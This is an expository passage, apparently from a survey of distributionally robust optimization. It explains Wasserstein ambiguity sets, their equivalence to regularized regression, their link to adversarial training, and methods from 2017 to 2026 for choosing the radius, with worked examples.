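The Wasserstein distance depends on how far probability moves, so it distinguishes an unseen demand of 101 from an unseen demand of 10,000. If distributions are piles of sand on a number line, the Wasserstein distance between two of them is the least total work needed to rearrange one into the other, where the work for each load is its weight times the distance it moves.

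Suppose demand is 80 or 120 with equal probability under one distribution, and 90 or 130 under another. Moving the probability at 80 to 90 and the probability at 120 to 130 takes an average move of 10. Moving 80 to 130 and 120 to 90 takes an average move of 40. The type-1 Wasserstein distance is the smaller average, 10. Moving 5% of a distribution's probability from 100 to 101 changes the distribution by a distance of 0.05, while moving it from 100 to 10,000 changes it by 495.

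In symbols,

$$W_c(P,Q)=\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[c(Z,Z')\big],$$

where the plan $\pi$ is a joint distribution whose two parts are $P$ and $Q$, and $c(Z,Z')$ is the cost of moving a unit of probability from $Z$ to $Z'$. The user chooses the cost. It can be a distance, a squared distance, or infinite for moves that the user rules out.

Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, use a photograph to show the difference between KL divergence and Wasserstein distance. An imperfect device records the photograph with too little contrast, and the nominal distribution is the histogram of grey levels in the recorded image. The true histogram has a KL divergence of 5.05 from the recorded one, but the histogram of a nearly black picture has a divergence of only 2.33. Any KL ball large enough to contain the true histogram therefore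 also contains that of the black picture. The Wasserstein distance ranks the two sensibly, at 30.7 for the true histogram and 84.0 for the black picture. KL divergence does not account for grey level 100 looking almost the same as level 101.

A Wasserstein ball of suitable radius can also contain the true distribution of a continuous quantity. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, point out that a KL ball around the sample cannot, whatever its radius. Every distribution in the KL ball gives each recorded value positive probability, but a continuous distribution gives any single value zero probability.

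### A price for moving data points

For a fixed decision, the worst case over a Wasserstein ball is a search over infinitely many distributions. A price makes it finite, as it did for KL. Any distribution $Q$ in the ball comes from a plan that spreads each data point's share, $1/n$, over new positions at an average cost of at most $r$, the radius. Charge a price $g\ge0$ per unit of cost. Since the plan does not exceed the budget, $g$ times the unspent part is never negative, and so

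$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(Z)]\;\le\;gr+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(Z)-g\,c(Z,z_i)\,\big|\,z_i\big]\;\le\;gr+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_z\big\{\ell(z)-g\,c(z,z_i)\big\}.$$

The last step replaces each data point's new positions with the single best one. Every price gives an upper bound, and the lowest bound equals the worst case:

$$\max_{Q:\,W_c(Q,P_n)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(Z)]=\min_{g\ge0}\;\Big\{gr+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_z\big\{\ell(z)-g\,c(z,z_i)\big\}\Big\}.$$

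The first term is the multiplier $g$ times the radius of the ball. In the second term, each data point moves to wherever the loss, minus a penalty for moving scaled by $g$, is highest. When $g$ is large, the point stays where it is. The optimal $g$ is also the rate at which the worst-case loss grows with the radius.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn proved the equality for losses that are the maximum of finitely many concave functions, and turned the right-hand side into a finite convex program, often a linear one. Until then, the standard method relied on global optimization, with no guarantee of finding the optimum. Blanchet and Murthy's *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (2016) proved the equality without the concavity condition and for nominal distributions other than the empirical distribution of a sample. Gao and Kleywegt independently did the same in a paper posted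 a few days later.

The grid operator's 100 MW line shows how the dual works. Suppose the three highest of ten recorded flows are 98, 95 and 92 MW, and the others are at most 90. A Wasserstein ball with a radius of 1 MW allows 10 MW of total movement across the ten records. The worst case moves the 98 to 100, using 2 MW, and the 95 to 100, using 5 MW. That leaves 3 of the 8 MW needed to move the 92, so three-eighths of that record's probability moves to 100. The worst-case overload probability is 23.75%.

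The optimal dual multiplier is 0.125 per MW. The record at 98 contributes $1-0.125\times2=0.75$, the one at 95 contributes 0.375, and the one at 92 contributes 0. The total is $0.125+(0.75+0.375)/10=0.2375$, the same answer. Gao and Kleywegt show that the pattern is general. If a worst-case distribution exists, there is one in which every data point moves to a single place, except that one may split in two.

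The worst-case expected loss can be infinite, or finite but not attained by any distribution. Suppose all the data are at 0, the loss is $z^2$ and the transport cost is plain distance. Moving a fraction $r/\rho$ of the probability to the point $\rho$ uses the whole budget $r$ and gives an expected loss of $r\rho$, which grows without limit as $\rho$ increases. To keep the worst case finite, the cost has to grow at least as fast as the loss, so squared losses need a squared cost.

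### From the worst case to a penalty

When the transport cost is plain distance, the effect of the radius on a decision depends on how steeply its loss can rise as the data move. For example, a newsvendor who sells copies at 10 loses 10 in revenue for every copy of demand that disappears below the order level, whatever the order is. A Wasserstein radius of 3 copies therefore lowers the worst-case expected profit by 30 for every order in the normal range, so the order that maximizes it is the one that ERM would pick. A very large radius could still make ordering nothing the best choice.

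In a predictive model, by contrast, the steepness of the loss depends on the coefficients. Logistic regression predicts a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$ from the sign of $\beta\cdot x$, where $x$ is the vector of inputs and $\beta$ the vector of coefficients. Its loss, $\log(1+\exp(-y\,\beta\cdot x))$, is near zero for confident correct predictions and grows almost linearly for confident wrong ones. Let the cost of moving an example be $\|x-x'\|$ if its label stays the same and infinite otherwise, so that only the inputs can move.

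Moving an input by a distance $d$ can lower $y\,\beta\cdot x$ by at most $d\,\|\beta\|_*$, where

$$\|\beta\|_*=\max_{\|v\|\le1}\beta\cdot v$$

is the dual norm, the largest effect of a move of length one. The loss rises by less than the score falls. If $g$ is at least $\|\beta\|_*$, no move pays for itself, and each example contributes its ordinary loss. If $g$ is any smaller, a long enough move always pays, and the maximum is infinite. The best price is therefore exactly $\|\beta\|_*$, and

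$$\max_{Q:\,W_c(Q,P_n)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\big(1+e^{-y_i\beta\cdot x_i}\big)+r\,\|\beta\|_*.$$

*Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) showed that minimizing the worst-case logistic loss over a Wasserstein ball reduces to ordinary regularized logistic regression as the cost of changing a label grows without bound. The radius of the ball becomes the weight on the penalty. *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning* (Blanchet, Kang and Murthy, 2016) made the equivalence exact and proved the same for support vector machines.

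The way the user measures distance between inputs determines the penalty. For two inputs with coefficients 3 and −4:

| Distance between two inputs | Penalty on the coefficients | Value for (3, −4) |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length of the change | Euclidean length | 5 |
| Largest change in any one input | Sum of absolute values | 7 |
| Sum of the absolute changes | Largest absolute value | 4 |

The logistic loss approaches its maximum slope only when predictions are badly wrong, so the worst case behind this penalty is a limit in which a shrinking share of the examples moves further and further in the wrong direction. For a model that predicts heart disease from blood pressure, a vanishing fraction of patients would have physically impossible readings.

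### Squared error and the lasso

With a squared loss and a squared cost, every data point moves. Let $e_i=y_i-\beta\cdot x_i$ be the error on example $i$, write $b$ for $\|\beta\|_*$, and let $r$ limit the root-mean-square distance that the inputs move. (The budget in the dual is then $r^2$.) Moving input $i$ a distance $t$ can raise its absolute error to $|e_i|+bt$, so in the dual each example solves

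$$\max_{t\ge0}\;(|e_i|+bt)^2-gt^2.$$

For $g>b^2$ the best distance is $t=b|e_i|/(g-b^2)$, and the maximum is $e_i^2\,g/(g-b^2)$. Writing MSE for the mean squared error, the dual becomes

$$\min_{g>b^2}\;\Big\{gr^2+\mathrm{MSE}\cdot\frac{g}{g-b^2}\Big\}.$$

The minimum is at $g-b^2=b\sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}}/r$. Substituting this value gives $\mathrm{MSE}+2rb\sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}}+r^2b^2$, so

$$\max_Q\;\mathbb{E}_Q\big[(Y-\beta\cdot X)^2\big]=\Big(\sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}}+r\,\|\beta\|_*\Big)^2.$$

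Minimizing the square is the same as minimizing what is inside the bracket. If the cost counts only the largest change in any one input (the sup-norm), the dual norm is the sum of absolute coefficients, and training minimizes

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}}+r\sum_j|\beta_j|.$$

Statisticians call this the square-root lasso. The lasso itself, which Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996, adds the same penalty to the mean squared error. Both shrink coefficients and set some to exactly zero, so they also select features. The worst case explains the form of the penalty. Under a sup-norm cost, moving all inputs by the same amount has the same cost as moving one. Their effects on the error add up, so each coefficient contributes its absolute value to the penalty. The penalty per unit of coefficient stays the same however small the coefficient is, so a feature that barely reduces the error gets a coefficient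 of zero.

Suppose a dataset has two examples, both with input 1, with outcomes 1 and 3, and the model predicts $\beta x$. Least squares gives $\beta=2$. With $r=0.6$, which is very large for this scale, the robust objective is $\sqrt{(\beta-2)^2+1}+0.6\,|\beta|$, and minimizing it shrinks the estimate to $\beta=1.25$.

The link between robustness and penalties is older than Wasserstein DRO. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2017), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, credit El Ghaoui and Lebret, who studied least squares under bounded errors in the data, with apparently the first such result. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor then derived the lasso's penalty in *Robust Regression and Lasso* (2008). They treated each feature as a column of numbers and allowed a separate error in each column, of Euclidean length at most $c_j$. The worst-case length of the error vector is then

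$$\|y-X\beta\|_2+\sum_jc_j|\beta_j|.$$

If every $c_j$ equals $r\sqrt n$, dividing by $\sqrt n$ gives exactly the square-root lasso objective above. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) presents this result as a standard theorem. Xu and colleagues also proved that an algorithm cannot be both sparse, in the lasso's sense, and stable, meaning that deleting one training example barely changes its results. Robustness to errors in the features therefore does not guarantee stability.

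Blanchet and colleagues describe the difference between their approach and this work as subtle. They measure perturbations as a distance from the sample's distribution, which lets them use probability theory to choose the ball's radius. They pick the smallest radius for which, with a stated confidence, the ball contains a distribution that the true coefficients fit best. In their tests on simulated and real data, this radius performed about as well as one chosen by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data to compare candidate values.

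### Where the equivalence stops

These formulas hold only when the model is linear in the inputs, the loss suitably matches the transport cost, the inputs can take any value, and the labels cannot change. If any of these conditions is relaxed, DRO is no longer equivalent to adding the familiar penalty.

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues call the assumption of exact labels untenable in most applications. If changing a label costs a finite amount $\kappa$, the worst case can flip the label of an example that the model classifies correctly. Flipping raises the logistic loss by exactly $y_i\,\beta\cdot x_i$, the model's confidence in the right answer, so it pays when the confidence exceeds $g\kappa$. The objective becomes

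$$\min_{g\ge\|\beta\|_*}\;\Big\{gr+\frac1n\sum_i\ell_i+\frac1n\sum_i\max\{0,\;y_i\,\beta\cdot x_i-g\kappa\}\Big\},$$

where $\ell_i$ is the ordinary loss on example $i$. The extra term is a penalty on very confident correct predictions, which standard regularization does not have. *A First-Order Algorithmic Framework for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression* (2019) treats this as the more relevant case in practice and develops a faster algorithm for it.

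When the inputs are bounded, as with pixels that must lie between 0 and 1, probability mass cannot move far, so the penalty overstates the worst case. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues note that the exact problem then becomes intractable, although a decomposition algorithm can still handle it.

For neural networks and other curved models, the simple connection survives only for small radii. If the loss is smooth, moving data point $i$ a short distance $t_i$ raises its loss by about $t_i\,\|\nabla_z\ell(z_i)\|_*$, where the gradient is taken with respect to the data point and not the model's parameters. Spending a squared-cost budget in the best way across all the points gives

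$$\max_Q\,\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;\approx\;\frac1n\sum_i\ell(z_i)+r\,\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i\|\nabla_z\ell(z_i)\|_*^2}.$$

For linear regression the second term is $2rb\sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}}$, the middle term of the exact formula. In a deep network the gradient differs from point to point, and the term penalizes sensitivity to the inputs at the training data rather than a norm of the coefficients. The approximation fails at larger radii because points can reach regions where the loss is much higher than a gradient-based estimate.

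### Adversarial training

Image classifiers can fail on pictures that differ from ordinary ones by changes too small to notice. Kuhn and colleagues connect DRO with adversarial training, the usual defence, in which the developer perturbs each training example to raise its loss and trains on the result:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_i\;\max_{\|z-z_i\|\le r}\ell(\theta,z).$$

Here every example may move at most $r$. A Wasserstein ball of radius $r$ limits only the average movement, so some examples can stay put while others move far, and the worst-case loss is always at least as high. Take a logistic model with a dual norm of 5 and one example with a score $y\,\beta\cdot x$ of 2. Its ordinary loss is 0.127. If the example may move by 0.1, the loss rises to 0.201. The Wasserstein worst case with radius 0.1 is 0.627, because the ball allows a small probability of a very distant input.

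Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2018), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, made the Wasserstein version usable for neural networks by fixing the price instead of the radius. Training then minimizes

$$\frac1n\sum_i\max_z\big\{\ell(\theta,z)-g\,\|z-z_i\|^2\big\}.$$

For each example, the algorithm takes a few gradient steps to increase the loss minus the penalty for moving the example, then updates the network on the perturbed example. The inner maximum is normally hard to find because the loss is not concave in $z$. But if the gradient of the loss in $z$ changes at a rate of at most $L$, any penalty coefficient above $L/2$ makes the penalized loss concave, and gradient steps then lead to the true maximum.

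Fixing the penalty $g$ also gives a guarantee. By the first inequality in the derivation of the dual, the training objective plus $gr^2$ is an upper bound on the worst-case loss on the sample for every radius $r$. Sinha and colleagues extended this bound to the population by adding a term for sampling error. For imperceptible perturbations, their method matched or outperformed the adversarial training heuristics of the time, with little more computation than ERM.

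The method certifies only moderate robustness, because a penalty large enough to make the problem concave corresponds to a small radius. The guarantee also requires a smooth loss, which excludes networks built from the common ReLU unit, whose slope jumps at zero. Finally, the method measures change by the squared distance between images, which treats a faint change to every pixel as similar to a large change to a few. That measure may have little to do with how pictures differ between two hospitals or two cameras.

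In *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling*, Wen and Yang (2025) consider relaxations through adversarial training too conservative, so they restrict the worst case to realistic data. Their ambiguity set contains the distributions that a diffusion model, a type of generative model, can produce while fitting the training sample to within a set tolerance. Such a model can generate new but realistic values. They tested the method on renewable-energy prediction, using data from other regions and years.

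| Training method | Average test error (mean squared) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0450 |
| Wasserstein DRO | 0.0342 |
| KL DRO | 0.0288 |
| Diffusion-based DRO | 0.0163 |

Wasserstein DRO did better than ordinary training but usually worse than KL DRO. Of the six test sets that Wen and Yang report separately, it outperformed KL only on the one closest to the training data. These results come from a single forecasting task. The tolerance on the diffusion model serves the same purpose as the radius, so the user still has to set it. The results do fit the approximation above, since a ball that mainly penalizes sensitivity to small input changes offers limited help when the data move a long way.

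### The moved data as a Bayesian's belief

A saddle point pairs a robust decision with a least favourable distribution. Its existence needs separate proof for Wasserstein balls, where a worst-case distribution may not exist. *Nash Equilibria, Regularization and Computation in Optimal Transport-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Shafiee, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2025) derives conditions under which a saddle point exists. It treats DRO as a game between a decision-maker who picks the model and an opponent, "nature", who picks the distribution. The saddle point is then a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side can improve by changing only its own. The paper also shows when both sides of the equilibrium can be computed. In its experiments, nature's choice consists of deceptive adversarial examples.

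The two-point regression has such an equilibrium. At $\beta=1.25$ the errors are −0.25 and 1.75. The worst case moves each input in proportion to its error, so the input of the example with outcome 1 goes from 1 to 1.12, and the input of the example with outcome 3 goes from 1 to 0.16. The mean squared movement is 0.36, the whole budget. Ordinary least squares on the moved data gives

$$\beta=\frac{1.12\times1+0.16\times3}{1.12^2+0.16^2}=\frac{1.60}{1.28}=1.25.$$

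A Bayesian who believed the moved data were the truth would choose the same slope without a penalty. In those data, high outcomes occur with low inputs more often than in the sample, so the input looks less useful. A statistician can inspect the moved data and ask whether measurement errors of that size are plausible, which is easier than judging a penalty weight of 0.6. Logistic regression with a plain-distance cost doesn't allow this check, because its worst case is only a limit and there is no distribution to inspect.

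### Explanation or new name?

Many researchers read the equivalence as an explanation of why regularization works. Practitioners had added penalties because they helped. Under the theorem, the penalty's weight is the ball's radius, its norm reflects which input changes are small in the Wasserstein distance, and the regularized training loss bounds the loss under every distribution in the ball. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues use this reading to derive bounds on the loss on new data that do not depend on the complexity of the model class.

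The opposite reading is that Wasserstein DRO, in these cases, is a new name for an old method. A data scientist who runs logistic regression with a Euclidean penalty is already doing DRO. The DRO formulation would return the same coefficients, so if regularized regression fails when the data change, the robust version fails too. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn recommend setting the radius by cross-validation or by resampling the data, because the radius from theory is too cautious. Cross-validation is also how people already choose penalty weights.

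The mathematics supports the second reading for the standard cases, and the first reading gives only one of several explanations for the penalties. Learning theory explains them as limits on model complexity, and a Bayesian obtains them from a prior belief that coefficients are small. Bariletto and colleagues derived regularized training by assuming a decision-maker who is neutral towards ambiguity. It is also doubtful that the penalty works because the ball contains the true distribution, since radii that perform well are often too small for the ball to contain it.

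The robust formulation is useful when the transport cost is not the standard one, because it then produces penalties that nobody had a reason to write down before. One example is the term for uncertain labels. *Knowledge-Guided Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides another, for a user who has little data but has a model from a larger, related source, such as a hospital with a risk model trained on a national population.

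Ordinary Wasserstein DRO shrinks the coefficients towards zero as the radius grows, which discards what the earlier model, with coefficients $\theta$, already knew. Wang and colleagues make it infinitely costly to move an input in any way that changes the earlier model's prediction. Every allowed move $\Delta$ then satisfies $\theta\cdot\Delta=0$, so the effect on the new model's prediction, $\beta\cdot\Delta$, equals $(\beta-k\theta)\cdot\Delta$ for any number $k$. For squared error, training minimizes

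$$\sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}}+r\,\min_k\|\beta-k\theta\|_*.$$

The coefficients now shrink towards a multiple of the earlier model's. If $\theta=(1,1)$ and $\beta=(3,1)$, the Euclidean penalty falls from 3.16 to 1.41, because it counts only the part of $\beta$ perpendicular to $\theta$. Since the factor $k$ is free, the earlier model can help even if its scale is wrong. With several earlier models, the penalty is the distance from $\beta$ to the nearest linear combination of their coefficients. If those combinations cover every direction, no move is possible, so the ambiguity set contains only the sample's distribution and the method reduces to ERM.

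Wang and colleagues report better results than existing methods in simulations with small samples. The gain comes from making the ambiguity set smaller in a direction the user trusts, taken from an earlier model. If that direction is wrong for the new population, the set leaves out the shifts that would reveal the error, and a larger radius pulls the coefficients more strongly towards the wrong direction. They therefore also offer a version with a finite transport cost, which lets the user trust the earlier model only in part.

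## 2017 to 2026: how large the ambiguity set should be

Once the user has picked a distance, the radius determines how cautious the result is. The standard advice from theory was to make the ball large enough to contain the true distribution, but that radius was far larger than the ones that perform well. Much of the work since 2017 has focused on justifying smaller radii or shrinking the set in other ways.

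### Containing the true distribution

If an ambiguity set contains the true distribution with 95% probability, then with at least that probability the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the true loss, for every possible decision at once. Ben-Tal and colleagues sized their divergence balls this way, and Delage and Ye their moment sets. For a Wasserstein ball around $N$ independent data points in $d$ dimensions, Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, gives the standard radius for large samples:

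$$r=\left(\frac{\log(c_1/\beta)}{c_2N}\right)^{1/\max(d,2)}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the accepted probability that the ambiguity set does not contain the true distribution. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the dimension and on the distribution's tails, which must be light.

The exponent makes the radius large. If $N$ points lie evenly spread through a unit cube in $d$ dimensions, neighbouring points are about $N^{-1/d}$ apart. A million points in 10 dimensions leave gaps of about 0.25, or four points along each axis. Most of a continuous distribution lies about that far from the nearest data point, so a better proof would not improve this rate. If the radius shrank like $N^{-1/2}$, it would be 0.001 for a million points, and halving it would take four times as much data. At the 10-dimensional rate of $N^{-1/10}$, halving it takes 1,024 times as much.

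A radius of 0.25 is severe for logistic regression, where the worst-case loss over a Wasserstein ball is the average loss plus the radius times the norm of the coefficients. A model that ignores its inputs has a worst-case loss of 0.69. Any model with a coefficient norm above 2.8 has a higher worst-case loss, even if it classifies every training example perfectly.

### Covering only what the decision needs

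Blanchet, Kang and Murthy used a weaker requirement, that the ball contain at least one distribution for which the true parameter is optimal. Suppose the task is to estimate the mean of a 10-dimensional quantity by minimizing squared error. Shifting every data point by the error of the sample mean gives a distribution with the true mean, so the ball only has to be large enough to include that distribution. If each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, the shift is about $\sqrt{10/N}$, or 0.003 for a million points. The dimension still affects the radius, but as a factor and no longer in the exponent. The same argument works for regression coefficients, where the moved data must make the average gradient of the loss zero at the true coefficients.

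Rui Gao reached the same rate for the reported loss. A small Wasserstein ball raises each model's average loss by roughly the radius times a measure of how steep the loss is. The sampling error of an average is of order $N^{-1/2}$, so a radius of that order is enough to cover it. The worst-case loss then bounds the true loss for all models in the class, apart from a remainder of order $1/N$.

Guo has evidence that a ball can be useful without containing the true distribution. In 4,000 simulated portfolio problems with five assets and 25 observations, balls around the plain sample had an average radius of 0.029. By a numerical approximation to the Wasserstein distance, none of them contained the true distribution, yet the worst-case loss was an upper bound on the true loss every time. Balls around a learned distribution had radii nearly five times as large and contained the true distribution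 in 95% of cases, but they did not produce better portfolios.

The guarantee for the smaller radius covers only one loss and one class of models. Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos (2023), in *Structured Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, point to controllers that solve a series of optimization problems under the same uncertainty and need a set that works for all of those problems. The smaller radius also depends on how complex the model class is, as Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2022) note in *Hedging Complexity in Generalization via a Parametric Distributionally Robust Optimization Framework*, whereas a radius chosen for coverage does not. A ball that allows an average movement of 0.003 also offers almost no protection if the population changes.

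### What a small radius buys

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2021), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, studied small divergence balls without considering whether they contained the true distribution. They found that a little robustness substantially reduces the variance of out-of-sample results and barely affects the mean.

The newsvendor shows why. A divergence ball around the demand distribution gives more weight to low-profit days, so the robust order is smaller. With normal demand of mean 100 and standard deviation 30, a price of 10 and a cost of 2:

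| Order | Average profit | Standard deviation of profit |
|---|---|---|
| 125 (best on average) | 716.0 | 249 |
| 120 | 714.7 | 237 |
| 115 | 710.7 | 223 |

Ordering five fewer copies lowers average profit by 1.3 and the standard deviation by 12. Ordering ten fewer roughly doubles the reduction in the standard deviation but quadruples the loss in average profit. Average profit is flat at its maximum, so ordering $\delta$ fewer copies, for small $\delta$, lowers it only in proportion to $\delta^2$, while the standard deviation falls in proportion to $\delta$.

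This flatness also makes the radius hard to tune on average performance alone, because the differences between radii near zero are smaller than the noise. Gotoh and colleagues found that radii chosen this way were often not robust enough, while a standard 90% confidence level could be far too conservative. They suggest resampling the data to estimate the mean and variance at each radius, then choosing a radius from the resulting curve.

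### Cross-validation and shifts

Most users choose the radius by cross-validation, which accounts for sampling error but not for shifts absent from the held-out data.

Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026) formalize the problem in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* by supposing that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases in deployment comes from some other, arbitrary distribution. The training data, including any part the user holds out, come from the original distribution whatever $\varepsilon$ is, so they carry no information about $\varepsilon$.

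One remedy is to tune on held-out data that differ from the rest in a way that resembles the expected shift. Chen and colleagues predicted house prices in California, training on the eastern half of the data and testing on the westernmost fifth. They tuned each method by holding out geographic blocks within the east. The average error in the west, in tens of thousands of dollars, was 12.7 for ERM, 12.3 for Wasserstein DRO and 13.0 for CVaR, so even with this tuning the standard DRO methods were not much better than ERM. Their own method had an error of 10.7. It gives weight $1-\varepsilon$ to a distribution fitted to the data and $\varepsilon$ to the single worst point in a region that holds nearly all the data. The test covers only one shift, and the gain may come partly from the fitted distribution.

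### Is DRO an optimal use of data?

Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2021), in *From Data to Decisions*, proved a sense in which it is. They consider rules that turn $N$ independent observations into a reported loss for each decision. They require the probability that the report is below the true loss to shrink at least as fast as $e^{-rN}$, whatever the true distribution. Among the rules that meet this requirement, the one with the lowest reports is DRO over the distributions $Q$ that satisfy

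$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat P\,\|\,Q)\le r,$$

where $\hat P$ is the sample. The divergence runs in the opposite direction from the one in the KL balls of the 2010s, so $Q$ may give probability to outcomes that the sample lacks.

The proof uses the classical result that data from $Q$ will look like $\hat P$ with probability about $e^{-N\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat P\|Q)}$. The set therefore excludes exactly the distributions under which the observed data would be too improbable. A rule that reported a smaller loss would understate the true loss too often under some distribution.

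For the trader with 100 recorded days, 30 of them wet, $r=0.03$ limits the chance of understating the loss to $e^{-3}$, or 5%. The highest chance of rain in the set is then 0.42, and the open stall's reported loss is 4.2. With 10,000 days, 3,000 of them wet, the reported loss is still 4.2, because the set does not shrink when $r$ is fixed. The extra data instead lower the chance of an understatement to $e^{-300}$, far below what any trader needs.

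The theorem is about the reported loss. The quality of the decision is a separate matter, and there ERM is hard to beat in large samples. Near the best decision $x^*$, the true loss is approximately $L(x^*)+\tfrac12H(x-x^*)^2$, where $H$ is the curvature. The ERM decision has a random error of variance about $v/N$ and almost no systematic error. A robust decision has about the same random error, plus a shift $b$ towards caution. The average excess losses are

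$$\tfrac12H\,\frac vN\quad\text{for ERM}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac12H\Big(\frac vN+b^2\Big)\quad\text{for DRO}.$$

Henry Lam proved a general version in 2021. For smooth problems, DRO, regularized training and a range of other data-driven methods cannot improve on the leading term of ERM's excess loss, even for a user who dislikes variation in that loss. The result assumes a large sample and no distribution shift. It doesn't cover Duchi and Namkoong's median example, which isn't smooth.

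DRO does have an advantage in theory when the model class is very complex. Write $W$ for the worst-case loss, $\hat x$ for the DRO solution and $x^*$ for the best model. Zeng and Lam split the excess loss into three parts:

$$L(\hat x)-L(x^*)=\big[L(\hat x)-W(\hat x)\big]+\big[W(\hat x)-W(x^*)\big]+\big[W(x^*)-L(x^*)\big].$$

The left bracket is at most zero if the set contains the true distribution, and the middle one is at most zero because $\hat x$ minimizes $W$. The remaining term depends only on the best model, no matter how many other models are in the class. For ERM, with the sample average in place of $W$, the left bracket can be positive. The usual approach is to bound the sampling error of every model at once, so the bound depends on the complexity of the class.

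Iyengar and colleagues compare the resulting error bounds. Apart from constants, the bound is $\sqrt{C/N}$ for ERM and for DRO with a small radius, where $C$ measures complexity, and $N^{-1/d}$ for DRO over a Wasserstein ball that contains the truth. With a million observations and $C=10{,}000$, the first bound is 0.1, and the second is 0.01 for three-dimensional data and 0.25 for ten-dimensional data. These are only upper bounds, so the method with the lower bound need not give the better model.

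### Leaving out implausible distributions

A ball that contains the true distribution also contains many distributions that are very unlikely to have produced the data, and users can exclude some of them using what they know about the problem.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization over Wasserstein Balls with i.i.d. Structure* (Kharitenko, Fochesato and colleagues, 2025) considers losses that depend on several independent draws from one unknown distribution. Suppose there are two draws, the nominal distribution is $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability, and the loss is minus the product of the draws. The expected product of two independent draws from the same distribution is the square of their mean, so the expected loss never exceeds zero at any radius. An ordinary ball over pairs of draws also contains distributions in which one draw tends to be high when the other is low, so its worst-case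 loss grows at least in proportion to the transport budget.

The set of independent pairs is not convex, so Kharitenko and colleagues approximate it with a series of convex problems. In a small test with two draws and a two-valued nominal distribution, the resulting bound was well below the ordinary one. But the problems grow so quickly that solvers can handle only a few draws and a few nominal values.

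Chaouach and colleagues assume instead that the components of the data are independent. They build a ball for each component and combine them. With ten one-dimensional components and a million observations, each ball has a radius of about 0.001, apart from constants. If each ball contains its component's true distribution with probability 99.5%, the combined set contains the true joint distribution with probability 95%. The assumption suits robots that face separate disturbances. It would be dangerous for power lines that one weather front can overload together, because the set would leave out distributions in which the overloads are correlated.

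*Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Papagoudis and Boskos, 2026) limits where the transport budget can go by dividing the range of outcomes into regions, each with its own budget. For the grid operator's ten recorded flows, the worst case used the whole 10 MW budget on the three highest records, giving an overload probability of 23.75%. If those three records have a budget of 3 MW and the other seven have 7 MW, the worst-case probability is at most 19%. Papagoudis and Boskos calibrate the budgets by simulation and offer no formula that guarantees coverage.

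Iyengar and colleagues centre the ball on a fitted parametric distribution, such as a normal one, instead of on the sample. The radius then has to cover the error in the fitted parameters, which shrinks quickly as the sample grows, and the distance between the true distribution and the nearest distribution in the chosen family, which does not shrink. If that distance is 0.1 in ten dimensions, the radius needed with a million observations is about 0.10, compared with 0.25 around the sample. Centring on the sample gives a smaller radius only after about ten billion observations. Iyengar and colleagues report better results than ERM and standard DRO on portfolio and regression tasks.

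In *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity*, Tsang and Shehadeh (2024) give the worst case over the ambiguity set a weight $\theta$ and the sample average a weight $1-\theta$. This is Ellsberg's rule for the urn, with the sample as the best guess. At $\theta=0$ the reported optimum is too low on average because of the optimizer's curse, and at $\theta=1$ it is too high if the set is large. Tsang and Shehadeh prove that, under mild conditions, some weight in between makes it correct on average. That weight depends on the unknown distribution, so the user has to estimate it.

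### Learning the centre and the radius

Guo uses one model to predict the nominal distribution and another to predict the radius. Guo then calibrates the radius on $T$ other tasks, usually simulated, whose true distributions are known. For each task, Guo records how far the predicted radius fell short of the distance between the nominal and true distributions. Guo adds the $k$-th smallest shortfall to every new predicted radius, where $k$ is $0.95(T+1)$ rounded up. If the new task is drawn in the same way as the others, the ball of this radius around the nominal distribution contains the true distribution with probability at least 95%. The method needs at least 19 tasks to give a finite radius. Guo's test on real stock returns had 12, so $k$ was 13 and the calibrated radius was infinite.

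In 25,000 simulated newsvendor tasks, the learned balls contained the true distribution 95.5% of the time, compared with 91.1% for balls centred on the sample. But the learned balls led to worse orders, with an average excess cost of 1.22 against 0.68. The radius does not affect the order in this problem, so the whole difference in cost came from the learned centre.

Guo then tested a neural network that predicts the distribution from context, including some contexts unlike any in training. The table shows how often each ball contained the true distribution, with 1,000 tasks in each condition.

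| Test condition | Centred on the plain sample | Centred on the learned prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Contexts within the training range | 95.3% | 94.7% |
| Unseen low contexts | 95.5% | 91.0% |
| Unseen high contexts | 95.5% | 76.2% |
| Prediction model deliberately misspecified | 68.9% | 19.4% |
| All tasks | 88.8% | 70.3% |

The learned centre also led to decisions with about 10% more excess loss. It did worst when the context was new or the model was wrong, which is when a user most needs the protection. The percentages are approximate. When Guo checked the numerical distance against exact values in a few cases, it was off by about a quarter on average.

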